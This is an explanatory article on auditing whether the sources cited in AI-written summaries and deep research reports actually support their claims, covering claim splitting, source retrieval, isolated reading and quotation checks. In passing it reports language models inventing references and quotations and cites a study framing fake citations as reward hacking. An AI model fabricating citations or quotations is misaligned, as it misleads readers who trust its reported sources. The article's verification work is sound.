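# Checking whether cited sources support the claims in an AI-written summary

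## What a citation check asks

In a citation check, someone reads the source cited for a statement and decides whether the statement follows from it. Lawyers, law clerks and peer reviewers have long done this by hand, usually for a few references at a time. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the job far larger because they write text with citations on any subject within minutes.

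Much of that prose is synthesized summary, a single text that combines material from several sources in new wording and uses links or numbers to show which source each sentence cites. Some summaries are a few lines above a page of search results. The longest come from deep research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and then write a cited report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer these agents. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the quality of 360 reports from nine such systems.

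### How the citations get there

A model can produce citations in several ways. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, classified 134 research papers on the subject and found 126 approaches that draw on outside documents. In 58% of these, the system searches first and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, adding citation markers as it writes. Google describes this sequence for its Gemini models. The model determines whether a search would help, writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with citations attached to parts of the text.

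In another 18%, the model writes its answer first, and the system then looks for a source for each claim. In 20%, users supply the documents, for example by uploading a report and asking for a summary. In the remaining 4%, the model fetches evidence partway through writing. These shares describe research papers published up to early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often products use each approach. Commercial systems can also divide the work among several agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent plans the work and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, with a separate sub-agent for citations.

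Whether a system finds sources before or after writing affects which errors are likely. A model that writes from retrieved passages has the source in its input, but in rephrasing it can drop a condition or combine two passages into a sentence that neither contains. When the sources come afterwards, the system searches for text that resembles the existing sentence. A page found this way will nearly always be on the topic, but it may not contain the claim. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested both orders on four datasets and found a trade-off in each between how much of the text carried citations and how many of the citations were correct. The quality of the search made more difference than the order.

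A model can also write references from memory, without any documents. It invents titles most easily in this setting.

### Existence, topic, support and truth

Someone who says they "checked the citations" may have checked any of four things: whether the source exists, whether it is on the topic, whether it supports the claim, or whether the claim is true. People often merge these questions, but a yes to one is little evidence of a yes to the next.

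Suppose a summary about Eastmere, an invented town, says "New LED street lamps cut night-time road accidents in Eastmere by 30 percent" and cites one link. If the link opens the timetable of the Eastmere swimming pool, the source exists but is off topic. If it opens a council report that gives the number of new lamps, their cost and the electricity they save but doesn't mention accidents, the source is on topic but doesn't support the claim. If it opens a council press release that gives the 30 percent figure, the source supports the claim, but the claim is still false if the press office compared ten months of accidents under the new lamps with twelve months under the old ones. The fall in accidents per month would then be about 16 percent.

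A claim can also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, accidents in Eastmere might have fallen by 30 percent even though the link led to the pool timetable.

From here on, a citation check means checking whether a cited source supports a claim. The claim passes if the source states it and fails if the source doesn't mention it, whether or not the claim is true. Support is easier to check than truth because a checker needs only the claim and the source, whereas judging truth may require everything else known on the subject. The verification step that Wu and colleagues built handles the two in order. It first opens the links attached to a claim to check support, and then, if needed, runs a limited search elsewhere to check truth.

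Programs can already check whether the papers cited in millions of references exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. They treated the rate of unmatched titles before chatbots as the rate of ordinary errors, and estimated from the excess that 146,932 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. Their method compares only titles, so a reference to a real paper passes even if the paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

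*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) distinguishes two failures that lawyers have met in court: citing a case that does not exist, and citing a real case that does not support the proposition. Its example of the second comes from a Pennsylvania defamation suit, in which a lawyer cited a genuine decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from. The decision contains nothing on the point. Anyone who looked up the case name would have found it and might not have checked further.

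Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, use a similar separation to score Chinese legal research reports. They check whether an authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim, which they call applicability. They multiply the three scores, so a real authority that doesn't support the claim still scores low. When they gave one model tools for searching statutes and cases, its average existence score rose from 0.901 to 0.911, but its applicability score fell from 0.908 to 0.875. These shifts are small and come from only 72 tasks, but the search tools did not improve how well the cited authorities supported the claims.

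Citations that don't support their claims predate AI. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who were given narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter exists and is about opioids and addiction, so it would pass checks for existence and topic, but it does not support a claim about people taking the drugs at home.

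### Why readers stop at a relevant page

A missing claim takes longer to notice than a dead link or a page on the wrong subject, because the reader has to search the source for it. The reader can stop after finding one sentence that contains the claim, but has to read to the end to conclude that it is absent. Most citations do little to narrow this search. Among the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and 12% cite specific sentences.

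Few people open the sources that an AI summary cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. The researchers tracked only the first three sources and collected the summaries days or weeks after the searches, so they may have missed some clicks. Many of the searches were also presumably not worth checking.

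That excuse is weaker for the students in a small experiment reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots and evaluate their accuracy. Even in ChatGPT, where the students clicked most, they clicked on only about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

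People report more checking than the click data show. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US users of AI systems, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. The gap between 94.7% and the 1% of clicks arises partly because the figures cover different products, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The most common method in the survey was to look for more information online, which tests whether a claim is true but not whether the cited source supports it.

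Links also raise trust before anyone opens them. A participant in the interviews by Warren and colleagues said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers less when the citations were random, so readers seem able to notice a plainly irrelevant source, though a source that is on topic but doesn't contain the claim is much harder to catch.

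In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour each on tasks they had already planned. Several encountered an "illusion of relevance", the study's term for listed sources that looked right from their titles or descriptions but turned out on closer inspection not to support the implied claims. One participant found that a paper with a "quite relevant" title had no bearing on the question. The participant guessed that a word in the prompt had brought it up, and said there was no way to know it was irrelevant without really checking the paper.

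Participants in the same study had other habits that would let an unsupported claim through. One looked up references in Google Scholar to verify that the publications existed, which does not test whether they support the claims. Participants often read only a paper's abstract. Six put off verification until they used the information in their own work. Another confirmed that one quotation was accurate and did not check the next two. Those who searched a source for the chatbot's exact words sometimes found nothing because the chatbot had rephrased the idea, and they could not tell from a failed search whether the chatbot had paraphrased the source or invented the claim.

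The study's 16 participants are too few to show how often readers stop checking once they see a relevant title. The study probably understates the habit, because participants mostly did not voice quick decisions not to check, so the observers missed them. The finding is still telling because the participants were trained researchers, nine of whom said they did not trust language models, and relevant-looking titles still misled some of them at first.

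Professional reviewers do much the same. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers, who said they trusted by default and checked only the citations that mattered most to a paper's argument. The researchers also looked at the guidelines of six major computing conferences and found no explanation of how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. In a separate survey reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

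### The steps of an audit

Better tools can make sources easier to check. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a reading interface that breaks a complex sentence into separate claims and shows excerpts from the sources for and against each one. An audit applies the same idea to a whole summary, but doesn't let the reader choose when to stop. The checker, a person or a language model, works through six steps in order.

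1. Divide the summary into claims, each a single statement that could be true or false by itself, and match them with their citations; this produces a list of claim–source pairs, each joining one claim to one source cited for it.
2. Obtain the full text of every source on the list, which produces a set of documents to read and a record of those that nobody could open.
3. Read each source separately with its claim in hand, which produces the passage that bears most closely on the claim, or a note that the whole source contains none.
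4. Judge each pair, which produces one of four verdicts: full support, partial support, silent or contradicts.
5. Count, for every general claim that rests on examples, the cited cases that meet all of its parts and do not repeat one another, which produces a number of clean supporting examples that is often smaller than the number of links.
6. Report the verdicts together with the number of pairs checked and the sources that stayed out of reach, which produces a result that another person can repeat and dispute.

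## Dividing a summary into claims and cited sources

An audit begins by turning prose into a list, because one sentence can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Take this invented sentence from a summary of research on a drug:

> The 2024 trial in 212 patients cut relapse by a third, so most clinics now use the drug [3][4].

If the sources confirm the trial's result but don't mention clinics, neither "supported" nor "unsupported" describes the sentence well. It holds five claims:

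1. The trial took place in 2024.
2. The trial had 212 patients.
3. In the trial, the drug cut relapse by a third.
4. Most clinics now use the drug.
5. Most clinics use the drug because of the trial's result.

The fifth claim, that clinics adopted the drug because of the trial, depends on the word "so" and is the easiest to miss. Someone could confirm the other four claims even if clinics had adopted the drug because it was cheap. The sentence cites two sources at the end, so there are up to ten claim–source pairs to check.

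This way of splitting text became common after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used it to score biographies written by chatbots. The paper divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. A language model proposed the split and human annotators corrected it. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

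The method gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong year in the trial sentence would count as much as a wrong effect. It also has no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim for each state. Further splitting eventually produces "California exists". A checker can stop when the next split would only produce claims that no reader would doubt.

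### Restoring context and keeping qualifiers

A claim taken out of its sentence may not make sense by itself. The five claims above leave out which drug the trial tested, what illness the patients had and when "now" is. The checker fills these gaps from the rest of the summary, replacing pronouns with names and "now" with the date of writing. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of claims that fact-checkers had investigated, gave its annotators similar instructions. One of its examples is "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated", which nobody can check without knowing when the speaker said it.

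Missing context is harder to notice when the claim reads as complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give a hypothetical sentence saying that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out electric vehicles, so a checker who finds Smith opposing regulation of AI might reject it, even though the original sentence was accurate. Their extraction program, Claimify, puts words it infers from the context in square brackets, so a reader can tell them from the summary's own words. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of deep research agents, keeps the original passage beside each extracted claim, so a bad rewrite is also easy to spot.

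Sometimes the context doesn't settle what a claim means. For example, a summary may refer to "most clinics" without specifying the country. When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence. That is reasonable for a program that needs clear claims, but an audit that did the same would favor vague summaries. It is better to keep the claim on the list and mark it as unclear.

Adding too much context is also a problem, because a mistake in the added words can make the checker reject a correct claim. In an example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The checker now has to judge the decade and the influence as well as the profession. *Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends adding just enough context to make the meaning unambiguous. *DnDScore* instead shows the checker both versions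 and asks for a verdict only on the short one.

Qualifiers such as "most", "up to", "may" and "in mice" are part of the claim, so they stay in. Wu and colleagues' checking instructions require the model to preserve all conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications. Without "most", the fourth claim becomes "Clinics now use the drug", and a report about three clinics would support it. Causal verbs should stay too. If the checker rewrites "cut relapse by a third" as "a third fewer patients relapsed", a study that only compared people who chose the drug with people who didn't could support the reworded claim.

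Common quality tests can miss such losses. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had split from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, and another 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. But "Clinics now use the drug" would pass both tests, since it follows from the original sentence and makes sense alone. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) advises discarding claims that the original sentence doesn't support, which removes additions but doesn't restore what the split left out. To find omissions, the checker has to see whether the claims together cover everything in the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson test this separately and call it coverage.

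### How the size of the pieces changes the score

Suppose the two sources confirm the three claims about the trial but neither of the claims about clinics. The sentence scores 0% if the checker treats it as one unit and requires full support, and 60% if the checker splits it into five claims. Splitting it more finely might add "There was a trial", "The trial had patients", "The trial tested a drug" and "The trial measured relapse", which would raise the score to seven out of nine, or 78%, even though the summary and the sources are the same.

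The effect is just as large on real text. Wanner and colleagues varied how they split the text, restored context and verified claims in a fixed set of biographies written by 12 language models. The average score was 33% with plain splitting, 46% when they restored context after splitting, and 62% when they restored context before splitting and also showed it to the checker. Scores from different audits are therefore hard to compare unless the audits split the text in the same way.

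Methods also differ in what they extract. The four methods that Metropolitansky and Larson compared for accuracy produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same collection of chatbot answers. The two that produced the most extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences in which human annotators had found no factual claim.

If the pieces are too large, a strict checker can reject a whole piece for one wrong detail, and a lenient one can accept it on partial evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports repeated cases of the second error, in which a model accepted claims with several parts after finding support for only some of them.

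One compromise is to keep the qualifiers attached to a core claim but judge each one separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) applies this to the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The population is the core, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. A wrong year then loses one point out of three instead of failing the whole claim. *TriQua* also counts a repeated piece only once, so restating the same context in several claims doesn't inflate the total. On 157 biographies, its scores were closer to human scores than those of two older methods, but its average error was only 4–10% lower than that of the method that keeps qualifiers inside whole claims.

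Splitting a summary into pieces that are too small loses the links between facts. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. They kept the events in each summary but changed their order, so that the text implied false causes. In one example, a woman's outing with another man appears to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first. FActScore, which checks each fact alone, scored 50.45 at telling the true summaries from the altered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best result, 64.23, came from GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, which is old and small, but a stronger model wouldn't fix a method that discards the order before checking. For the same reason, the "so" in the trial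 sentence needs its own line on the list.

Given these trade-offs, it's unclear whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the best claim size depends on which model verifies the claim.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and human annotators marked the evidence for each one. Splitting improved a model's verdicts on the rumours when each claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. A list of claims is therefore most useful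 to a checker who finds the relevant passage for each one.

### Which claims a citation covers

The two markers in the trial sentence don't show which source belongs to which claim. Source 3 might be the trial report and source 4 a survey of clinics. Both would then fail a check that required each source to support all five claims. A trial report, for example, wouldn't be expected to include the number of clinics that later adopted the drug.

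Listing all ten pairs avoids guessing what the writer meant, provided that the checker then asks two questions: whether the sources, alone or together, support each claim, and whether each source supports at least one claim in the sentence. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of AI-written research syntheses, scores citations by the second question. This is fair to a source that the writer cited for one part of the sentence, but it is lenient, because a source that confirmed only the year of the trial would pass. The checker therefore still needs to ask the first question.

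Sentences without a citation marker are harder to assign to a source. ResearcherBench assigns a source to a claim only if the marker directly follows the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use backward attribution, which also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. They chose this rule because language models often use one reference for several related claims. People do too, so ResearcherBench's rule would make many properly sourced sentences look uncited.

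But backward attribution can also charge a source with claims that it was never meant to support. Suppose the trial sentence ends this paragraph:

> Relapse is common in the first year. Older drugs often cause weight gain. The 2024 trial in 212 patients cut relapse by a third, so most clinics now use the drug [3][4].

Onweller and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim. This paragraph then has two pairs and two uncited sentences under the strict rule, and six pairs under backward attribution. If both sources fully supported the last sentence but didn't mention first-year relapse or weight gain, two of two pairs would pass under the strict rule, but only two of six under backward attribution. The first two sentences do need a source, but their problem is a missing citation rather than a false one. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, 39–77% of the leading models' citations passed the factual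 check, and some of the failures could be missing citations of this kind.

Another approach gives an uncited claim the citations of the earlier sentence it depends on. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that only 62.5% of the checkable claims in AI-written reports had their own citation marker, while the rest relied on citations elsewhere in the report. For each of these remaining claims, a language model picks the earlier sentence that the claim builds on and copies that sentence's citations to the claim. Later sentences therefore inherit citations from earlier ones, which is the reverse of backward attribution.

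Han and colleagues compared the results with expert annotations for 131 claims. On average, 71% of the citations the model recovered were right, and it recovered 74% of those it should have. Taking every nearby citation, using the widest window they tried, recovered 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of the citations taken were right. They left out claims that the model had already misclassified, so performance on a whole report would be lower.

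They argue that wrong guesses do little harm, since an inherited citation counts only if the source supports the claim. That prevents false passes but still allows false failures, because a claim traced to the wrong source is recorded as "not supported". An auditor can limit the damage by marking each claim-source pair as explicit or inferred and reporting them separately. If most failures are among the inferred pairs, the rule used to infer them may be the cause.

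### Citations that don't offer support

Writers also cite sources for background, for comparison or to acknowledge an opposing view. Legal writers often signal these uses with phrases such as "see also", "cf." (compare) and "but see" (contrary authority). In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) worked with three legal analysts to sort citations into three roles. Substantive citations offer a case as direct support for a legal rule, procedural citations record what happened earlier in the same case, and secondary citations give background, comparison or contrary authority. Verma tested only the substantive citations, which made up 69–70% of the citations in two collections of court opinions and legal briefs.

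An auditor who treated the other 30% of citations as support would mark correct citations as failures. Suppose a summary says "The drug cuts relapse, but see a smaller trial that found no effect", and cites the smaller trial. That trial contradicts the claim that the drug cuts relapse, which is why the writer cited it. The auditor should instead check whether the source is a smaller trial that found no effect. When a citation only points to further reading, the summary makes no factual claim about the source beyond its topic, so the auditor can note the citation's role and leave it out of the count.

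AI-written summaries mostly attach numbers or links without such phrases, so by default the auditor should treat a citation as support unless the wording shows otherwise. The auditor should also decide the citation's role before opening the source, because an auditor who finds that the source doesn't support the claim may be tempted to reclassify the citation as "background". Language models can sort citations by role, though imperfectly. Verma's classifier reached an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1 against expert labels, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

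### Recording uncited claims

An uncited claim stays on the list with an empty source field, as in the extraction instructions in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026). Wu and colleagues give such claims a separate "not cited" status so that nobody confuses a missing citation with a source that failed to load.

Not every uncited claim needs a source. *ReportBench* (2025) lists uncited factual claims separately and excludes opinions and common knowledge. Han and colleagues distinguish sentences that restate the report's own content, claims that need no citation because they are general knowledge or the author's own results, and claims that need a source but have none. Only the last kind is a fault, and Han and colleagues leave it out of their factuality score, although it lowers a separate score for how much of the report has evidence behind it. Sorting claims this way is error-prone. The model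 they chose reached an F1 score of 0.79 at separating claims with a traceable source from all the others, so a person should check its labels.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) separates the share of claims that have a citation from the share of cited claims that the evidence supports. Both figures are necessary because a writer can improve the second by citing less. Suppose a summary makes 100 claims that need a source and cites sources for 60 of them, and the sources support 54 of those 60. The citations are 90% accurate. If the writer deletes the six bad citations but keeps the claims, accuracy rises to 100%, while the share of all claims with a supporting source stays at 54%.

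## Obtaining and reading each source separately

The list of claims and citations shows which documents the checker has to open. For each claim–source pair, the checker then works through these steps:

1. Open the cited document, confirm that its title, author and date match the citation, and save a dated copy.
2. If the full text is out of reach, record "could not check" with the reason and go on to the next pair.
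3. Search the text for the claim's key terms and for other ways of wording them. Read the whole text before concluding that the claim is absent.
4. Copy out the words that bear on the claim.
5. Run a string search to confirm that those words occur in the saved copy.
6. Give a verdict on this pair alone. Consider several sources together only after each pair has its own verdict.

### Getting the document that the summary cites

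Web pages can change after a summary cites them. If a newspaper reported that a drug cut relapse by a third and later corrected this to a fifth, the page will now contradict a claim it supported when the summary was written. If a public web archive has the earlier version, the checker should check the claim against that version and note the correction separately, because anyone who clicks the link today will see the corrected page. Saving a copy lets someone who disputes the verdict read the same text. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations from models that search the web, comes with a fixed snapshot of its data so that others can recompute its results.

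Research papers often exist in several versions, such as a free preprint and a journal article behind a paywall. The preprint is a reasonable substitute if the checker labels it as one. But a claim that is missing from the preprint may still be in the article, so the checker shouldn't record "silent" based on the preprint alone.

Programs can fetch many of the sources. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, describe a program that tries a paper's identifiers, then open archives, and finally a web search. For 412 cited papers, it obtained 94.9% of the abstracts but only 80.8% of the full texts. It rejects files with fewer than 1,500 characters and files that begin as corrections or retraction notices, since these can be mistaken for the article. A different paper of normal length would pass both tests, as would a publisher's page with a long abstract, so someone still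 needs to compare the title and authors with the citation.

Library access can make a large difference to how many sources a checker can obtain. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked two AI coding agents to find articles mentioning a weather pattern called the Spanish plume, and compared the results with a known set of 102. Without a university library login, Codex found 42 and Claude Code found 15. With the login, they found 82 and 79. The agents were searching for articles, not checking citations, but a checker would meet the same barriers, and not all of them were paywalls. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so before the login the agent found none of the society's 11 articles, although they were free to read. The publisher of the journal *Weather* offers many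 older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. A person with a browser could open some of these documents, so that is worth trying before giving up.

If every route fails, the verdict is "could not check". An unreadable source is not evidence against the claim, and Wu and colleagues tell their checking model not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. *Verified Misguidance* likewise marks a link to a government website that had closed as impossible to evaluate.

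Automatic checks can easily treat a source they can't find as one that doesn't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a verification program that, partly for this reason, agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. A language model with web search then re-examined the 31,980 citations that the program had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. If the model couldn't verify a citation either, the program's label stood, so a source that neither could reach might still count as fabricated. When checking whether sources support claims, a claim whose source can't be reached should stay marked "could not check".

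Access can also be partial. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review, labels each source as full text, abstract only, or mentioned in another source, and doesn't use the last kind as evidence. An auditor can label the pairs on the list the same way.

Pairs whose sources can't be read also belong in the reported result. Suppose a checker can read the sources for 80 of 100 pairs and finds full support in 72. That is 90% of the readable pairs, but the fully supported share of all 100 could be from 72% to 92%.

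### How shortened sources hide support

Suppose an AI-written summary claims that most clinics now use a drug, and cites a survey. A table on page 9 shows that 61% of clinics use it. The abstract mentions only that the survey covered prescribing habits. A search engine's excerpt shows two sentences from the introduction. A program that cuts off long documents stops at page 5, and a machine-made summary of the survey says only that use of the drug "has grown". A careful checker given only one of these versions would record "silent", even though the full survey supports the claim.

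Abstracts often leave out evidence that is in the body of the paper. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, took short statements about genes from a database on *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba, along with the papers that the database's curators had cited for them. Of 1,857 pairs, the abstract supported the detailed statement in 816, supported only its core in 654, and wasn't sufficient in the other 387, or 21%. For example, one statement was that mutants lacking a certain gene are less sensitive to a signalling chemical. The cited paper's abstract describes the study only broadly, and the evidence is in the body. A checker who read only abstracts would have judged the support partial or insufficient for more than half of these citations, even though specialists had chosen them. The proportions are approximate because a language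 model assigned the labels and a few of the citations may be mistaken.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) supports this with a much larger comparison. It searched a collection of scientific papers for uses of AI methods and found 26,390 from the full texts but only 7,202 from the abstracts. This difference matters when interpreting audits that judge citations by abstracts, such as *MagTrace* (2026), which tests systems that trace findings about magnetic materials through the literature. For the systems that searched for papers, more of the unsupportive abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it. Some of the papers whose abstracts did not address the claim may support it in their later pages.

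Abstracts can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that they rarely include experimental conditions, limits on the population studied or acknowledged limitations. If a drug cut relapse by a third only in patients who finished the course, but the abstract leaves out that condition, a checker who reads only the abstract will wrongly accept a claim about all patients.

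A common compromise is to start with the abstract and open the paper only when the abstract doesn't settle whether it supports the claim. Sadeghi and colleagues' program, which works this way, settled 61 of 91 test claims from the abstract, 57 of them correctly. For the other 30, it gave a model the passages from the paper most similar to the claim. This corrected 13 verdicts but made 7 correct ones wrong. A few of those 7 new verdicts may have been right about the full paper, because the test's labels describe what the abstracts show. The method saves time, but it never opens the body of a paper whose abstract seems to support the claim, so it can't find a restriction stated only there.

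Excerpts have a similar weakness. In *VERIRAG* (2025), a model gives a first verdict based on snippets and can request the full paper only if the snippets suggest that it contains the evidence. Snippets from the wrong part of the paper may not suggest this, and the model then won't get the full paper. Wu and colleagues don't give their checker search snippets as evidence.

Cut-off documents are harder to notice because the text the checker receives looks like an ordinary paper. In a test of literature search, *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) capped each reading at 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper. A citation checker with that limit would miss the rest. An auditor can catch this by comparing the length of the text the model received with that of the saved copy, and by confirming that the last paragraph is present. Tables, footnotes and appendices need a separate check because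 PDF-to-text converters often garble or drop them.

When a checker reads a model's summary of a source instead of the source itself, details that the summary omits can seem to be missing from the source. To save money, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarize every cited page before a larger model judged whether the page supported the claim. Any detail that the small model left out could then count against the report. Deep research agents create the same problem when their sub-agents write notes for the agent that drafts the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) asks human annotators whether a report's sentences match such notes. This helps locate where an error arose, but a sentence can match a note that misstates the web page.

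### What the checker should not see

A checker who reads each source separately sees only one claim and one source at a time. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) defines citation checking this way, with the checker taking one citation marker at a time and comparing the claim with the full text of the cited paper.

The checker reads each source without seeing the summary's argument, because the argument gives reasons from outside the source to accept the claim. After reading a paragraph about why clinics would want a new drug, a checker may mistake a survey reporting "growing interest" for evidence that most clinics use it. The checker doesn't need the paragraph for names and dates, which are already in the claim.

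The checker reads each source with the others hidden because facts carry over from one to the next. A checker who has just read in a trial report that there were 212 patients may not notice that a press article cited for the same number doesn't give it, and so may wrongly count the article as support. Extra evidence can also make a model's verdicts worse, as it did in Akhter and colleagues' experiment.

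The checker doesn't see any earlier verdict, whether from a person or a model, because seeing one may lead the checker to adopt it instead of reading closely. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested a similar risk with four language models that judged whether cited documents were still in force. The models could read the documents and also saw a publisher's record of which ones had been replaced. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer of those outdated documents than when they had only the texts. This happened even when the record said only, and truthfully, that it listed no replacement. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete reversed most of the decline in three of the four models. Although the study tested a record rather than a verdict, it suggests that a model may stop looking for problems when another input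 implies that there are none. People who see a model's label before choosing their own may do the same.

A language model should get a new session for each pair of claim and source, because earlier claims and verdicts otherwise remain in its input. A person can shuffle the list so that pairs from the same sentence don't follow one another. When a summary cites one long report for twenty claims, rereading the whole report for each claim takes a lot of work. A person can reasonably read it once and then judge the claims one by one, going back to the text for each.

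### Reading the source before the claim

Even a checker who sees only the claim knows what to look for in the source. Suppose the claim is that a drug cut relapse by a third. In the source, 30% of untreated patients relapsed and 24% of treated patients did, a reduction of a fifth. Elsewhere, the source mentions that a third of the patients had relapsed before the trial began. A hurried checker looking for "a third" may find that sentence and stop reading.

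In a stricter variant, the reader first gets a neutral question, such as "How did relapse differ between treated and untreated patients?" The reader writes down what the source reports, with the passage and any conditions, and only then sees the claim and compares the two. The question must not contain the answer, as "Did the drug cut relapse by a third?" does.

The variant takes longer, and someone other than the reader has to write the questions. If a question is broad, the reader may also leave out a detail that the claim depends on. The reader should therefore be free to return to the source after seeing the claim, but should keep the original note unchanged. The extra work is most worthwhile for a summary's central claims and for numbers, where a near match is easy to accept.

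### Copying out the supporting words

Requiring a quotation makes the checker find the words behind a verdict. Without one, the checker may be relying on memory or a general impression of the source. Liu and colleagues advise their model to search for short, distinctive phrases and then, if the search is inconclusive, to read the document in sections. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* also try paraphrases. If the checker finds nothing, there is no quotation to inspect, so the record should list the search terms and confirm that the checker read the whole text.

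A program can then test whether the quotation is in the saved copy, which catches the quotations that models sometimes invent in their reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use a test that accepts three kinds of match:

- **Exact:** the quotation matches the source character for character.
- **Normalized:** it matches after the program removes differences in capitals, spacing, quotation marks, dashes and reference markers.
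- **Elided:** it contains an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side occur in the source in the same order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two must remain.

A quotation that replaces words with an ellipsis can match its source and still misrepresent it. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The drug cut relapse in mild cases but not in patients with severe illness." The quotation "The drug cut relapse … in patients with severe illness" would pass a program's check because both fragments appear in the right order, but it reverses the finding about severe illness. An auditor can avoid this by requiring whole sentences or by having the program print the omitted words.

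If a string search doesn't find a quotation in the source, the checker must return to the source. The quotation may be invented, but a hyphen at a line break or a badly converted table can also make the search fail. If a citation names a page, the words should be on that page. Liu and colleagues count a genuine quotation on the wrong page as a false citation, which is a sensible rule for court documents. In other settings, an auditor could record that the source fully supports the claim but the page number is wrong.

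Passing the test shows only that the words are in the source. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 language models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. They then showed a judging model only the question, the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. One claim was that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the week.

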